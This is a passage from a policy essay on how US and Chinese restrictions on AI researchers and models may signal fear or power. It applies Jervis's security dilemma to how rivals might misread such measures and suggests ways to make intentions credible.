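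| Families included | Yes, for some executives | Fear of losing people, strongly | No | Little fear of losing people |
| Open release continued | Yes, with licences proposed for some models | Limited fear of the technology | Not tested, as both models were closed | Nothing |
| Reversed under pressure | No, officials extended the approvals | A lasting motive, weakly | Yes, after 18 days | A short-term fear, or a show of power |

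Whether a government publishes its restrictions is only weak evidence of what it fears. A government that wants to deter leaks should publish its rules, because people can't obey a rule they haven't heard of. Keeping approval requirements quiet makes more sense if officials worry that an announcement would frighten researchers into leaving early. But they might also keep the requirements quiet to hide from foreign spies which people matter most.

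Officials who restrict particular individuals must think those people know or can do something unusual. The American order covered a narrow set of models but an extremely broad group of people. If officials had feared a particular foreign intelligence service, they could have excluded only the citizens of a few countries. They excluded even Canadians, which suggests haste or a wish to show their power at least as much as a careful judgement about spies.

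According to unnamed sources, China's travel restrictions extend to families, which is the most revealing detail about the country. Controlling where an executive's daughter goes on holiday does little to protect secrets, and makes most sense if officials fear that the whole family would settle abroad.

China still lets its AI companies post their models' weights online, which a government terrified of those models would not allow. That doesn't necessarily show confidence, because a country in second place can use free models to win customers from the leader.

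American officials may have lifted the order because they feared one flaw in Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic had fixed it, or because they wanted concessions from the company and had won some. China's refusal to retreat reveals less than it seems to, because the researchers covered by its approvals can't easily protest in public.

The details of China's measures are consistent with a government that values its researchers and fears losing them to rivals and to emigration. The American order could reflect a sudden fear of two models and of the foreigners who might use them. RUSI's explanation about power over companies fits the order nearly as well, and the published evidence can't rule out either explanation.

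### How rivals may respond

When one country restricts its researchers, its rival has to guess why. Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains how a wrong guess can hurt countries that both want only to be safe. In a *security dilemma*, whatever one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, so they take precautions of their own. The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) gives the example of a government that evacuates civilians during a crisis. The government may just be careful, but its opponent may think it is about to attack.

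An AI restriction could cause the same confusion. Suppose Washington withdraws a new hacking model from foreign users to give hospitals time to fix their computers. Officials in Beijing don't know the reason and suspect the United States is saving the model for an attack. They forbid their best security researchers to travel or publish. American analysts notice the silence, as Flyorov did, and conclude that China has made a breakthrough.

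Unlike the two states in a prisoner's dilemma, both countries in this example would rather stay open if they could be sure the other would too. They restrict because neither can be sure.

According to Snyder, Jervis showed that this danger is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when others can't tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. AI models that can hack are close to this worst case, because the ability to find a flaw helps both those who want to repair it and those who want to break in. Better security for model weights is much less alarming, because it stops a rival from stealing the model but doesn't suggest any plan to use it.

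Jervis also found that people tend to overestimate how much of the harm an opponent causes is intentional, and to underestimate how much the opponent is reacting to them. American officials might therefore see China's travel curbs as part of a plan to overtake the United States, even though the curbs were partly a response to American companies hiring Chinese engineers. But he did not conclude that governments should always assume the best, since two countries can misunderstand each other and still have interests that conflict.

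There is little public evidence that the two governments' domestic restrictions have set off such a spiral. Most of China's measures came too early to be a reaction to the June order, since the first reports of the travel approvals and the rules on sending technical staff abroad appeared before it. The cabinet approved the exit rules 17 days after Lutnick's letter, but a regulation that also covers visas and phone scams must have taken much longer to draft.

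The talks about limiting foreign access to Chinese models are more likely to have been a response to the United States, because Reuters reported them in July, soon after the United States had cut off foreign access to two of its own models. But China left those limits out of its October draft, and the commerce ministry denied aiming the draft at any country. The Chinese professor who complained in state media about foreign restrictions could just as easily have meant American chip controls.

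American officials have not publicly justified the June order as a response to China's travel curbs either. Both countries seem to have been more concerned about suspected theft than about each other's domestic rules. The New Indian Express reports that each had spent months accusing the other of stealing its AI models' capabilities.

Domestic politics can also make a measure look more like a response to a rival than it is. In the June 2026 Brookings discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, the participant Edelman says some people on both sides truly see a race. He doesn't think competition with China motivates most American policy, although the United States does well economically and politically when it has a competitor. An official who wants more power over AI companies might therefore talk about China because it persuades people at home, and a listener in Beijing might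 believe that China is the real reason for the measure.

Countries outside the rivalry have reacted more visibly. RUSI reports that a group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission proposed measures to build up Europe's own AI infrastructure. Both plans were probably under way before the June order, but RUSI thinks the order strengthened the case for them by showing that allies could lose access to a model overnight. RUSI also cites Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. These governments have less reason to care whether Washington acted from confidence or fear than whether it might do the same again.

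After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. If an American order withdrew another model, US officials could use the channel to explain that they were fixing a flaw. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe them, since a government planning an attack could say the same thing. The explanation would be more credible if the Americans also shared details of the flaw that Chinese hospitals could use to protect themselves, because a government planning an attack would not want to give those away.

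Jervis recommended "doing things in twos", such as balancing a threat with a concession. China could apply this by tightening the security of its model weights while publishing the criteria for its travel approvals and letting researchers attend conferences on AI safety. American analysts would then have less reason to read meaning into every Chinese researcher's absence from a conference.
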